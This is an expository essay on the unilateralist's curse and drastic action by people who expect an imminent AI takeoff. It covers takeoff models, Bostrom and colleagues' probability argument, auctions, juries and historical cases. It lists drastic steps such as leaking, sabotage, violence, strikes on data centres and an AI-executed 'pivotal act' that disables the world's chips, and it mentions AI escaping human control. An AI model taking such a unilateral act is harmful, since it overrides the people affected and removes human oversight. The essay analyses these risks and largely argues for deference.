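# The unilateralist's curse and drastic action by those who expect an imminent AI takeoff

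## What is meant by takeoff, drastic action and acting alone

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for risky steps to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone and each follows only its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their invented cases, a team of vaccine researchers accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team want to keep quiet about it, but one member thinks publication would do more good than harm and talks about it at a conference, so the others can no longer keep it secret.

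Such situations are common in artificial intelligence, because many people and organisations could each take a large step without asking the others. Some of them believe that AI will soon become far more capable than people and escape human control, so waiting for agreement seems pointless to them. Whether that belief excuses acting alone or makes it more dangerous depends first on exactly what they believe.

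### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it by its pace, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

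As AI systems take over more of the work of AI research, the effect is like hiring more and faster researchers. This leads to better AI systems, which can take over still more of the work, and this feedback loop drives takeoff. Several things slow the loop down: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks are hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. The speed of takeoff depends on whether the gains from automating research outweigh these constraints.

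Economists often write this as *dA/dt = kAʳ*, where *A* is AI capability, *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly current capability speeds up further improvement. Capability grows exponentially if *r* is 1 and more slowly if *r* is below 1. If *r* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and capability reaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He adds that hyperbolic growth requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, and that the most explosive phase would probably end once that time could shrink no further.

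Chan and colleagues use a related measure, the returns to research effort, with the same dividing line at 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the figure stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. This projection depends heavily on those assumptions. The data are limited, and if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, better software alone could not produce an explosion.

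A fast takeoff lasts days to months, too short for institutions to respond in their usual way. Writers define the term differently. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, uses "fast" for minutes to days and "moderate" for months or years, while *AI takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, includes months in "hard takeoff". For the question of acting alone, the exact length matters less than whether a court, a legislature or a board could do anything useful before the takeoff ended.

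### Near and sudden are different beliefs

People often confuse the belief that takeoff will start soon with the belief that it will be over quickly once it starts. The first is about timing, which the field calls "timelines", and the second is about speed.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra supposes that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. People who agree on that date can still disagree about what happens next. On the fast view, AI speeds up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems arrive within months, and those systems then need months, weeks or days to produce technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, this feedback loop is incomplete until machines also do the physical work of making chips and building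 data centres, so the change is more gradual, though it still takes only years. Many sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, with no takeoff. Cotra suspects that much of the disagreement about AI risk is now about what follows human-level AI, and that many of the unworried expect it soon but expect very little to happen afterwards.

The two beliefs are related, but writers disagree about how. Cotra thinks that a slower takeoff probably goes with a later start. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues nearly the opposite, that a slow takeoff is more likely if human-level AI comes soon. Both can be partly right. If AI research is very hard, takeoff starts late and proceeds slowly. But for any given level of difficulty, a gradual takeoff means that useful AI starts helping with the research earlier, so human-level AI arrives sooner.

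Each belief makes ordinary channels look slow for a different reason. The belief about timing does so because laws can take years to pass. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal (April 2021) to entry into force (August 2024). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027. Anyone who accepts that forecast will conclude that a law whose drafting starts today will probably take effect after such AI arrives.

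In a fast takeoff, evidence of danger would arrive when little time is left to act on it. Lawmakers usually act after something has gone wrong. Ord notes that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare in advance. They warn that once it begins, "the window for action may close". Someone who expects a sudden takeoff as late as 2045 can share this worry.

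Someone who expects a sudden takeoff in two decades has that time to build institutions. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff next year has little time beforehand but some time during it to notice and correct mistakes. Only a takeoff that is both near and sudden seems to leave no room for ordinary procedure, and people who expect one are the most likely to take drastic action.

Even so, the combination does not settle what to do. Lifland and colleagues respond to their own forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, both of which need many parties to consent. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls on governments to act now and not wait for another warning. Mowshowitz, a commentator who puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026)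 that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails with no fallback when the crucial events come later. An irreversible step that makes sense only if takeoff comes by a particular date is bad by the second criterion.

### The steps at issue

An initiative is a step with large effects on others that any one of several actors could take alone, meaning without anyone else's agreement. The actor may be a single engineer, a company or a government. Bostrom and colleagues call this setting a unilateralist situation, and they include cases where one actor can block a step. When a step needs everyone's consent, the party most pessimistic about it can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can by veto. An initiative is drastic if it is very harmful to others or hard to reverse. Eight kinds come up in the debate over AI.

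The drastic action that needs the fewest resources is publishing or leaking dangerous information, such as a training method or a way around a model's safeguards. Bostrom and colleagues give a precedent from nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, when perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and printed it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy from public scrutiny.

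A developer can also release a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished system. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Starting or speeding up an AI project in order to get there first is also drastic, though less obviously so. People who do this reason that somebody will build the AI anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, saw in 1939 that uranium fission might make a bomb and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on one and confided in colleagues, which Bostrom et al. say set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme that followed, because he decided he had overestimated the German threat, but the project continued.

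People with power over an AI company can remove its leader. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within a week. Sabotage means damaging chips, code, power supplies or training runs to slow AI down. Violence means attacks on the people who build AI.

A state might attack a rival's data centres with missiles or by hacking them. Chan and colleagues note that if an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, rivals would have a reason to strike first. A state might also attack to enforce a ban on large training runs. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superhuman AI, called for such a ban to be indefinite and worldwide, and for states to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he stressed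 that he meant states enforcing an international ban, never private attackers.

A pivotal act is a single action meant to prevent all later AI catastrophes, usually by stopping others from building dangerous AI. The standard example is using a powerful AI system to disable the world's advanced AI chips on its owner's orders.

| Step | Who could take it | Is it lawful? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
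| Publishing or leaking information | Anyone who has it | Publishing one's own findings usually is; leaking secrets usually is not | No |
| Releasing weights | The developer, or an insider or thief with a copy | Usually for the developer; not for a thief | No, once others have copies |
| Starting or speeding up a project | A company, an investor, a government | Almost everywhere | Partly: the project can stop, but the knowledge and the rivals it provoked remain |
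| Removing a company's leader | The board or the controlling owners | Yes, if they follow the company's rules | Largely |
| Sabotage | An employee, a hacker, a foreign intelligence service | No | Often, as far as the equipment goes |
| Violence against people | Almost anyone | No | No |
| Attacking a rival's data centres | A state with the military or cyber forces | Only in narrow cases, chiefly self-defence or with Security Council approval | Buildings yes; deaths and a war, no |
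| Pivotal act | Whoever first controls a sufficiently powerful AI | Most versions would break many laws | No; permanence is the aim |

Whether an action is legal is a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. A company may legally release model weights that nobody can ever recall, while sabotage is a crime even if an engineer can repair the damage in a month. A single actor who stays within the law could therefore still take some irreversible steps. For reversible steps, Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder form of the curse, in which people waste effort undoing mistakes and those who act may end up in a tug-of-war with those who reverse their actions.

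The number of possible actors also varies widely between actions. Only a few states could destroy a well-defended data centre, whereas thousands of employees could leak information. The more actors there are who could take a given action, the more likely it is that at least one of them badly overestimates its value.

### Honest disagreement and selfish racing

Companies and states also race each other for selfish reasons, which is a separate problem from the curse. Two firms may agree on how dangerous a new model is and still both rush to build it, because the winner keeps the profit while everybody shares the danger. In the curse as Bostrom and colleagues define it, all the actors want the step to happen if it would serve the common good and not otherwise, and they disagree only about whether it would.

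"The Unilateralist's Curse" compares the problem to auctions. When bidders each estimate what an oil field is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins and tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. The bidder bears that loss, whereas a unilateralist's mistake harms everyone, even though the unilateralist meant to help. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or biased. People may underestimate the value of an action as often as they overestimate it, but those who overestimate it are the ones who act.

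The two problems differ in what would happen if every actor learned the true consequences of their actions. The curse would disappear, because no one would still want to take a harmful step, but the race could continue.

People with the same values can disagree about drastic action because they disagree about a fact, such as when takeoff will happen. Suppose two engineers at an AI company share the same values and have read the same documents. Both know of a dangerous flaw in the company's training methods, and both think publishing the details would alert legislators but also help less careful rivals. One expects takeoff in fifteen years and doesn't publish, thinking regulators will find the flaw in time. The other publishes because they expect takeoff in eight months and think regulators won't find the flaw before then.

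Real actors seldom have such pure motives. Bostrom and colleagues allow that some Security Council vetoes reflect national interest and others a sincere view of the common good. The founder of an AI company may really want careful people to develop advanced AI first and also stand to become very rich. Yudkowsky claims that the industry selects for groundless optimism, since anyone whom others could talk out of it would not be running an AI company. If so, the curse already affects who founds these companies, and financial incentives add to the effect. He offers Elon Musk as an example but no systematic evidence, so his claim is only a plausible suspicion.

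There are three positions in the debate about what a well-meaning actor should do. Bostrom and colleagues favour deferring. Under their principle of conformity, anyone in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act or block alone, by enough to remove the curse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone because the historical record does not show that this is harmful on the whole. Someone who expects a near and sudden takeoff can add that a chance not taken now may never return. Yudkowsky would act only through law, because he thinks unlawful violence would not stop AI even if someone were willing to commit it. He wants states to ban the dangerous work everywhere and to enforce the ban with force that anyone can predict and avoid.

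## Why the most optimistic of many well-meaning actors decides

The case for deferring rests on a short probability argument, which Bostrom and colleagues use to show how quickly the unilateralist's curse grows with the number of people who could act.

### The calculation

Suppose N people could each take the same step without the others' agreement. The step's true value, V*, is how much it would help or harm the common good compared with leaving things as they are. If V* is above zero, somebody should take the step, and if it is below zero, nobody should.

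Nobody knows V*, so each person estimates it. Each estimate equals V* plus a random error, d, which is independent of everyone else's. Each person acts if their own estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues call people who follow this rule naive because they don't account for the others who face the same decision.

Now suppose the step is harmful, so V* is negative. A person takes it by mistake only if their error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means that d must be greater than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each person then holds back with probability F(−V*) and acts with probability 1 − F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N people hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

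1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

Bostrom and colleagues work through an example in which V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. One person deciding alone wrongly acts 15.9% of the time, because that is how often a normal error is more than one standard deviation too high. The chance that at least one person acts rises to 49.9% with four people (rounded to 50% in the paper), 57.8% with five and 96.8% with twenty.

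"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a hypothetical case that runs roughly as follows. Each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides in favour, and the planet cools. Suppose the scheme's true value is −1 and each nation's estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, about three of the twenty would judge the scheme beneficial, so it would be surprising if none did. Newsrooms regularly face the same problem. When many journalists hold a document that could endanger somebody, it becomes public if even one editor thinks the public interest outweighs the danger.

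This can happen without bias or bad motives. Each person judges the harmful step correctly 84% of the time, but because any one of them can take it alone, it is avoided only if all of them judge correctly.

This helps when the step is good. If V* is +1, a lone decision-maker misses the opportunity 15.9% of the time, while five people all miss it only about once in ten thousand times. But one person already takes most good steps, so extra people add little benefit when the step is good and a lot of risk when it is bad. Suppose that half of the steps that come up are worth +1 and half are worth −1. A lone decision-maker would gain 0.34 per step on average. Five naive people, each just as competent and well-meaning, would gain 0.21, and twenty would gain only 0.02.

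Biased judgement is a separate problem, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas discuss in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper. Optimists are more likely to take harmful steps even when only one person can act. Pessimism offsets the curse, but often not by enough. If all twenty people in the example underestimated the step's value by half a standard deviation, each would act only 6.7% of the time, but the chance that somebody acted would still be about 75%.

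The same working paper proves that the chance of a mistake approaches certainty as the number of people grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the step is so harmful that even the largest error couldn't make it look good. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, but very large ones are rare, so the chance rises slowly for an obviously terrible step. If V* is −3, the chance that at least one person acts is under 3% with twenty people and 74% with a thousand. The curse is therefore worst for steps whose value is hard to judge and for steps that many people could take.

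### Auctions and juries

The winner's curse in auctions has a longer history. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971 in bidding for drilling rights, according to *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988). Even a winning company that makes a profit suffers from the curse if the land is worth less than its experts estimated.

*On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, supports the engineers' claim with a mathematical model and extends it well beyond oil. According to the engineers, a company's estimates can be correct on average over all the land it bids for and still be too high for the land it wins. The company could therefore check its experts' whole record, find no bias, and go on losing money. Similarly, a unilateralist with an excellent record of judging such steps should still worry when no one else wants to go ahead, because that is when an overestimate is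 most likely.

Thaler reports an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students in Boston. Each jar was worth $8, and the students' average guess was only $5.13. But the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost about $2 each. The students' general caution didn't prevent these losses, because the winning bids came from the top of the range.

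The number of bidders matters too. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, each bidder received a private, imprecise estimate of what an object was worth. Groups of three to five usually made money. Groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per auction, when sound bidding would have earned them $4.68. This was partly because people bid more aggressively against more rivals, even though the risk of having overestimated the object was a reason to bid less. Naive actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model don't become bolder as the group grows, so the experiments probably overstate how quickly their results would worsen.

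Evidence from real markets is more mixed, and *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey of the research, says that whether the effect exists is "hotly debated" among economists. Thaler cites one study of 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico, which found that companies lost an average of about $192,000 per lease. Another study of the same sales, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the companies profited. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders in that study would have earned more by bidding less.

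These disputes are about whether companies correct for the problem, and they don't affect the arithmetic. An oil company that bids hundreds of times can learn from its losses, but someone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model may never have faced a similar decision. Bostrom and colleagues think people who could act alone should, like a careful bidder, allow for the chance that their estimate is the highest.

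A much older result seems to suggest the opposite, that large groups can make very good decisions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer. The chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows.

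Both results hold for the same people with the same opinions. If five people each judge the harmful step correctly 84% of the time, a majority will favour it only 3.1% of the time, but at least one will favour it 57.8% of the time. Condorcet's theorem is about votes, and Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about numerical estimates. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth while its highest estimate gets further from it. The figures for a step whose true value is −1 are as follows.

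| People able to act | Chance that at least one acts | Highest estimate, on average | Chance that the group's average estimate is above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | −1.00 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | −0.44 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | +0.03 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 57.8% | +0.16 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82.2% | +0.54 | 0.08% |
| 20 | 96.8% | +0.87 | 0.0004% |

Twenty people together have almost perfect information about whether to take the step, but the group almost always makes the wrong choice because the most optimistic person acts without using what the others know.

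Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that voters' judgements are seldom independent, because people share sources and influence one another. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible. Pooling opinions would therefore usually produce a better judgement than the most optimistic member's, though by a smaller margin than the table's right-hand column suggests.

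### Austin's rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues are unsure whether publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb did more harm than good, but they have no doubt that introducing rabbits to Australia did. Thomas Austin, a wealthy English settler in Victoria, asked his family in England to send him rabbits to hunt on his estate, and reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm".

*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that 24 rabbits reached Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. Other accounts give 13, the number that left England; the rabbits probably bred before or during the 80-day voyage. Within three years there were thousands, and in 1865 Austin told a newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his own land. The rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest rate on record for an introduced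 mammal.

Nobody has been able to undo the introduction of rabbits to Australia. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*, Western Australia built a fence more than 3,000 kilometres long, but rabbits got past it before it was finished. In 1950 scientists released a virus that killed enormous numbers of rabbits, but the survivors developed resistance, as they later did to a second virus. The museum estimates that there are at least 150 million wild rabbits and that they cost the economy over $200 million a year.

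Historians had long blamed Austin for the invasion, but some geneticists thought it came from several separate introductions. Alves and colleagues compared the DNA of 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia, and found that the decision of one person, Austin, had started it. Fifty-seven of the 62 Australian rabbits belonged to a single genetic group, although they came from places thousands of kilometres apart. The group's closest British relatives live in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught the wild rabbits they sent him.

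The case fits the model less well in other ways. Other people reportedly released rabbits before Austin did, although Bostrom and colleagues' statement that many people were in a position to introduce wild rabbits suggests that the others had held back. Alves and colleagues count more than 90 importations of rabbits into mainland Australia before 1859, with releases into the wild reported in at least 30% of those cases. Most of these rabbits were domestic, and their descendants died out or stayed in one place. Some of Austin's were wild, and Francis Jiggins, the study's senior author, suggests in the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle* that this may have helped them adapt to Australia's dry climate.

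Austin did roughly what dozens of others had done, but with more dangerous animals, so he probably wasn't the one optimist among many people who had considered the idea and rejected it. Rabbits had been mostly harmless for seventy years, which gave him good reason to expect no harm, and his neighbours would have made the same mistake if he had asked them. There is also little sign that he was thinking of the common good, since he wanted something to shoot. The case is therefore weak evidence that the most optimistic person decides, though it is good evidence that one person can do lasting harm to a continent without meaning to, and that earlier luck is a poor guide to whether the next attempt is safe.

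### What the model assumes

The rabbits show how much depends on the model's simplifications, of which four matter most here.

The first is that a step has the same value whoever takes it. This is nearly true of leaking a secret, which is out whoever leaked it. It is much less true of starting an AI project, because a careful company and a careless one may build very different systems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy it gains a decisive advantage and the second gets almost nothing. Such a race is a separate problem from the curse, because each competitor cares a great deal about who is first.

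The model also treats people's errors as independent. Bostrom and colleagues concede in the working paper that real actors have overlapping information and start from different assumptions. If everyone made exactly the same error, a group of any size would take the harmful step 15.9% of the time, just as one person would. Real groups fall between these two cases. Overlapping information makes a lone optimist less likely to act against everyone else's judgement, but it also makes consulting them less useful, because they may share the mistake. People who expect an imminent takeoff are likely to have read the same few forecasts, so an error in those forecasts could mislead many of them at once.

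A third simplification is to set the value of doing nothing at zero. This is harmless as a choice of scale, since V* is only the difference between acting and not acting. But people must also judge what will happen if nobody acts, and they can get this wrong too. If that judgement adds a second independent error as large as the first, the chance that at least one of five people takes a step worth −1 rises from 57.8% to about 75%. Someone who believes that takeoff is imminent may expect a catastrophe if nobody acts, and even a very harmful step can look better than that.

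Finally, each person in the model decides only once. In practice, someone who holds back today can act next month, which creates more chances for a mistake. If five people made independent estimates of the action's value on four occasions, and acted the first time one was above zero, the risk would be the same as with twenty people deciding once. A person's later estimates usually depend partly on earlier ones, so the real increase would be smaller. Time also lets people learn from new evidence and from noticing that nobody else has acted. Someone who thinks the opportunity will vanish within months has little reason to wait and learn more, and is likely to act on the first favourable estimate.

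## The case for deferring to others

Someone who acts on the first favourable estimate relies on the judgement most likely to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone acting "out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should reduce their likelihood of taking or blocking a step alone to the level that "*ex ante* would be expected to lift the curse". *Ex ante* means before anyone knows how the step turns out. A policy lifts the curse if a group whose members all followed it would no longer take too many steps, or too few, because of the curse.

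The principle still allows acting alone, and it applies to blocking an action as well as taking one. A country that can veto a treaty should become less ready to use its veto, just as a company that can release a dangerous model should become less ready to release it.

The best argument for the principle is that one person's decision to take a step makes a difference only if nobody else would take it, and the others' restraint is evidence against the step. Suppose that the true values of possible steps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that five people each estimate one step's value with an error of the same typical size. A person whose estimate is +1, and who knows nothing else, should expect the step to be worth +0.5, because on average half of such an estimate is error. If she learns that the other four all judged the step harmful, she should expect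 it to be worth about −0.54. For this to follow, she only has to think that the others are about as well informed as she is.

The principle works much better if everyone follows it. If one of five naive people resolves never to act and the others carry on as before, the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 falls only from 57.8% to 49.9%.

### Sharing, adjusting and complying

Bostrom and colleagues describe three models of how people could follow the principle. In the simplest, collective deliberation, people share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of reaching agreement. But discussion takes time, people may not know who else could act, and well-informed people often still disagree. Sometimes telling the others is itself dangerous. For example, an engineer who has found a flaw in a training method can't ask every rival laboratory whether to publish it without revealing the flaw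 to them.

In the second model, people adjust their beliefs to take account of what the others believe. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if rational people start from the same prior beliefs, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), then those probabilities must be equal, so there would be no lone optimist. But real people seldom start from the same beliefs, and it is hard to make everyone's honest opinion common knowledge.

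People can also adjust without communicating. A careful bidder at an auction works out what the object would be worth if the bid won, and bids less than the raw estimate. Economists call this bid shading. Someone who could act alone can likewise ask what the step would be worth if their own estimate were the highest and everyone else held back. In practice this means setting a bar, T, above zero and acting only on estimates that exceed it. When true values and errors both follow the standard normal distribution, the best bar for N people is the one that maximises

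∫ V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)ᴺ] dV

Here P(V) is how common steps of true value V are, and the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person's estimate exceeds the bar. The best bar is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The same formula gives 1.13 for five people and about 1.8 for twenty. If one person's estimate is exactly at the bar and everyone else's is below it, the step's expected value is zero.

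Evidence can also come as a yes-or-no signal. In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each person sees a green or a red light, and that green correctly signals a good step 75% of the time. Suppose that half of all steps are worth +1 and half are worth −1. One person who acts on every green light gains 0.25 per step on average, but five people who all do so gain only 0.12. They do best if each randomly acts on about 43% of green lights, which raises the gain to 0.21.

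Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that nobody can improve on the best shared strategy of this kind by departing from it alone. A person who cares only about the common good therefore has no reason to defect. The proof assumes identical people who can't communicate. Communication would help them a great deal, since the five would gain 0.40 with a majority vote. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also finds that rational, altruistic agents can do far better by voting.

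Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do these calculations. The value of a real action is seldom a single number, and the best threshold for acting depends on how many others could act and how reliable they are. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) supports this doubt with eight experiments on 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. People often imposed a risky event on everyone when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious, but usually not cautious enough.

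The blogger zachfreitasgroff suggests in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* that people may already conform by instinct about as much as they should, in which case also conforming deliberately would make them too timid. However, Lewis and colleagues' participants usually acted too readily. Aversion to responsibility did reduce excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The heads of the leading AI companies fit those conditions better than the thousands of employees who could leak a secret.

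Under the third model, moral deference, people keep their own beliefs but let the group decide what to do; they "comply in action, defy in thought", as Bostrom and colleagues put it. An engineer who is sure that takeoff is eight months away can stay sure and still decline to act on it alone. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's justification of legal authority. Raz held that people should obey an authority if they would do what they have reason to do more reliably by obeying than by relying on their own judgement.

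### How well the rules perform

Almost any rule that leaves the group with one decision instead of many removes the curse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule in which the tallest person able to take the step decides and everyone else holds back. They also compare more serious rules by their payoffs in a group of five. The figures below apply their model to steps worth +1 and −1, which are equally common.

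| Rule for five people | Takes a step worth −1 | Takes a step worth +1 | Average gain per step | What people must know or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above zero | 57.8% | Over 99.9% | 0.21 | Nothing |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.34 | Who is tallest |
| Each uses a bar of 1.13 | 8.0% | 94.9% | 0.43 | How many can act, and how reliable they are |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.47 | Everyone's vote, and a promise to respect the result |
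| Pooling all estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.49 | Everyone's evidence |

Perfect knowledge would bring a gain of 0.50, so a majority vote captures nearly all of the possible benefit. Letting the tallest person decide ignores four-fifths of the group's information, but it still does much better than having five people act separately. However, it exposes the group to that person's biases, and nobody would accept such a rule.

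Bostrom and colleagues also consider deferring to existing institutions, such as laws and customs. In the model, the payoff of this rule depends on how the institution decides. A competent regulator who judges alone would do about as well as letting the tallest person decide, and an assembly that votes on good information could do much better. Institutions can also be informal. For example, after the publication of two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that others might misuse. The rule's main advantage is that many people already accept these institutions, though some institutions are biased and some fields have none.

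When people can't communicate, they can imagine a vote and act only if they think a majority of those able to act would be in favour. If everyone predicts correctly, this works as well as a real vote. But predicting correctly requires some knowledge of what the others think. In the model, a person who knows only their own estimate will expect a majority to agree whenever that estimate is above zero, so five such people would behave exactly like naive ones. The imagined vote therefore helps only if unusually optimistic people realise that they are unusual.

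### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was working with genes from a tumour virus. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack worried that such genes might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers, and Berg agreed to hold off. Others continued, and by the summer of 1973 they had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Alarmed scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to respond.

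The result was a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in which eleven signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

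Nobody could enforce the letter, and many scientists thought it unnecessary. Even so, in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) report that everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided, over outspoken opposition, that the research should resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976. Riskier experiments required stronger precautions, such as airlocks and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed various laws but passed none, but the institutes paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules.

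The 1974 moratorium is good evidence that a field can hold back without a law, even when many of its members think the danger is exaggerated, but poor evidence that holding back prevented any harm. Berg and Singer say that scientists did millions of such experiments over the next twenty years without any documented hazard to public health. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, later called it "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. A biologist who ignored the letter would probably have hurt nobody, but no one could have known that in 1974.

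Caution also caused fairly little delay. Only seven months passed between the letter and the conference, and regulators relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated. Someone who expects takeoff in eight months would think a seven-month delay far more serious.

AI companies also pay for their own research, so no single funder can hold them to an agreement. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause that would not need an agreement. A leading company would announce that it had stopped trying to make its models more capable, move the staff concerned to safety research and products, and resume training if its rivals did not follow. Like the signatories of 1974, it would go first and invite others to join. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

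### Who gets a vote

At Asilomar, the people who could do the experiments largely decided on behalf of everyone the experiments might harm. Critics complained that scientists were taking the lead on a matter of public concern. The same complaint applies to Bostrom and colleagues' voting rules, because they count only those able to take the step. Such people are often easy to identify, but they may be unrepresentative. Some people can't take a step because they thought it a bad idea and never acquired the means, so leaving them out biases the vote towards those in favour. Counting only those able to act also seems morally questionable if, for example, two of the three people able to act are in favour and almost all of the millions whom the step would affect are against.

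One alternative is to give a vote to everyone competent to judge. But outsiders may lack crucial information, and if the question is whether to reveal a secret, nobody can brief them without revealing it. The working paper suggests imagining how a majority would vote if they knew the secret and had to decide whether to reveal it to people who didn't. Another alternative is to include everyone the step would affect. This is fairer but slower, and most voters would know less. A wider vote doesn't always favour caution, since the public may want to hear what a whistleblower's colleagues would rather keep secret.

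There is also a case for denying a vote to some of those who can act. Suppose five nations could each cool the planet, and four agree to accept a majority decision. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be unfair to let that nation influence the others when it won't accept the same limit on its own freedom.

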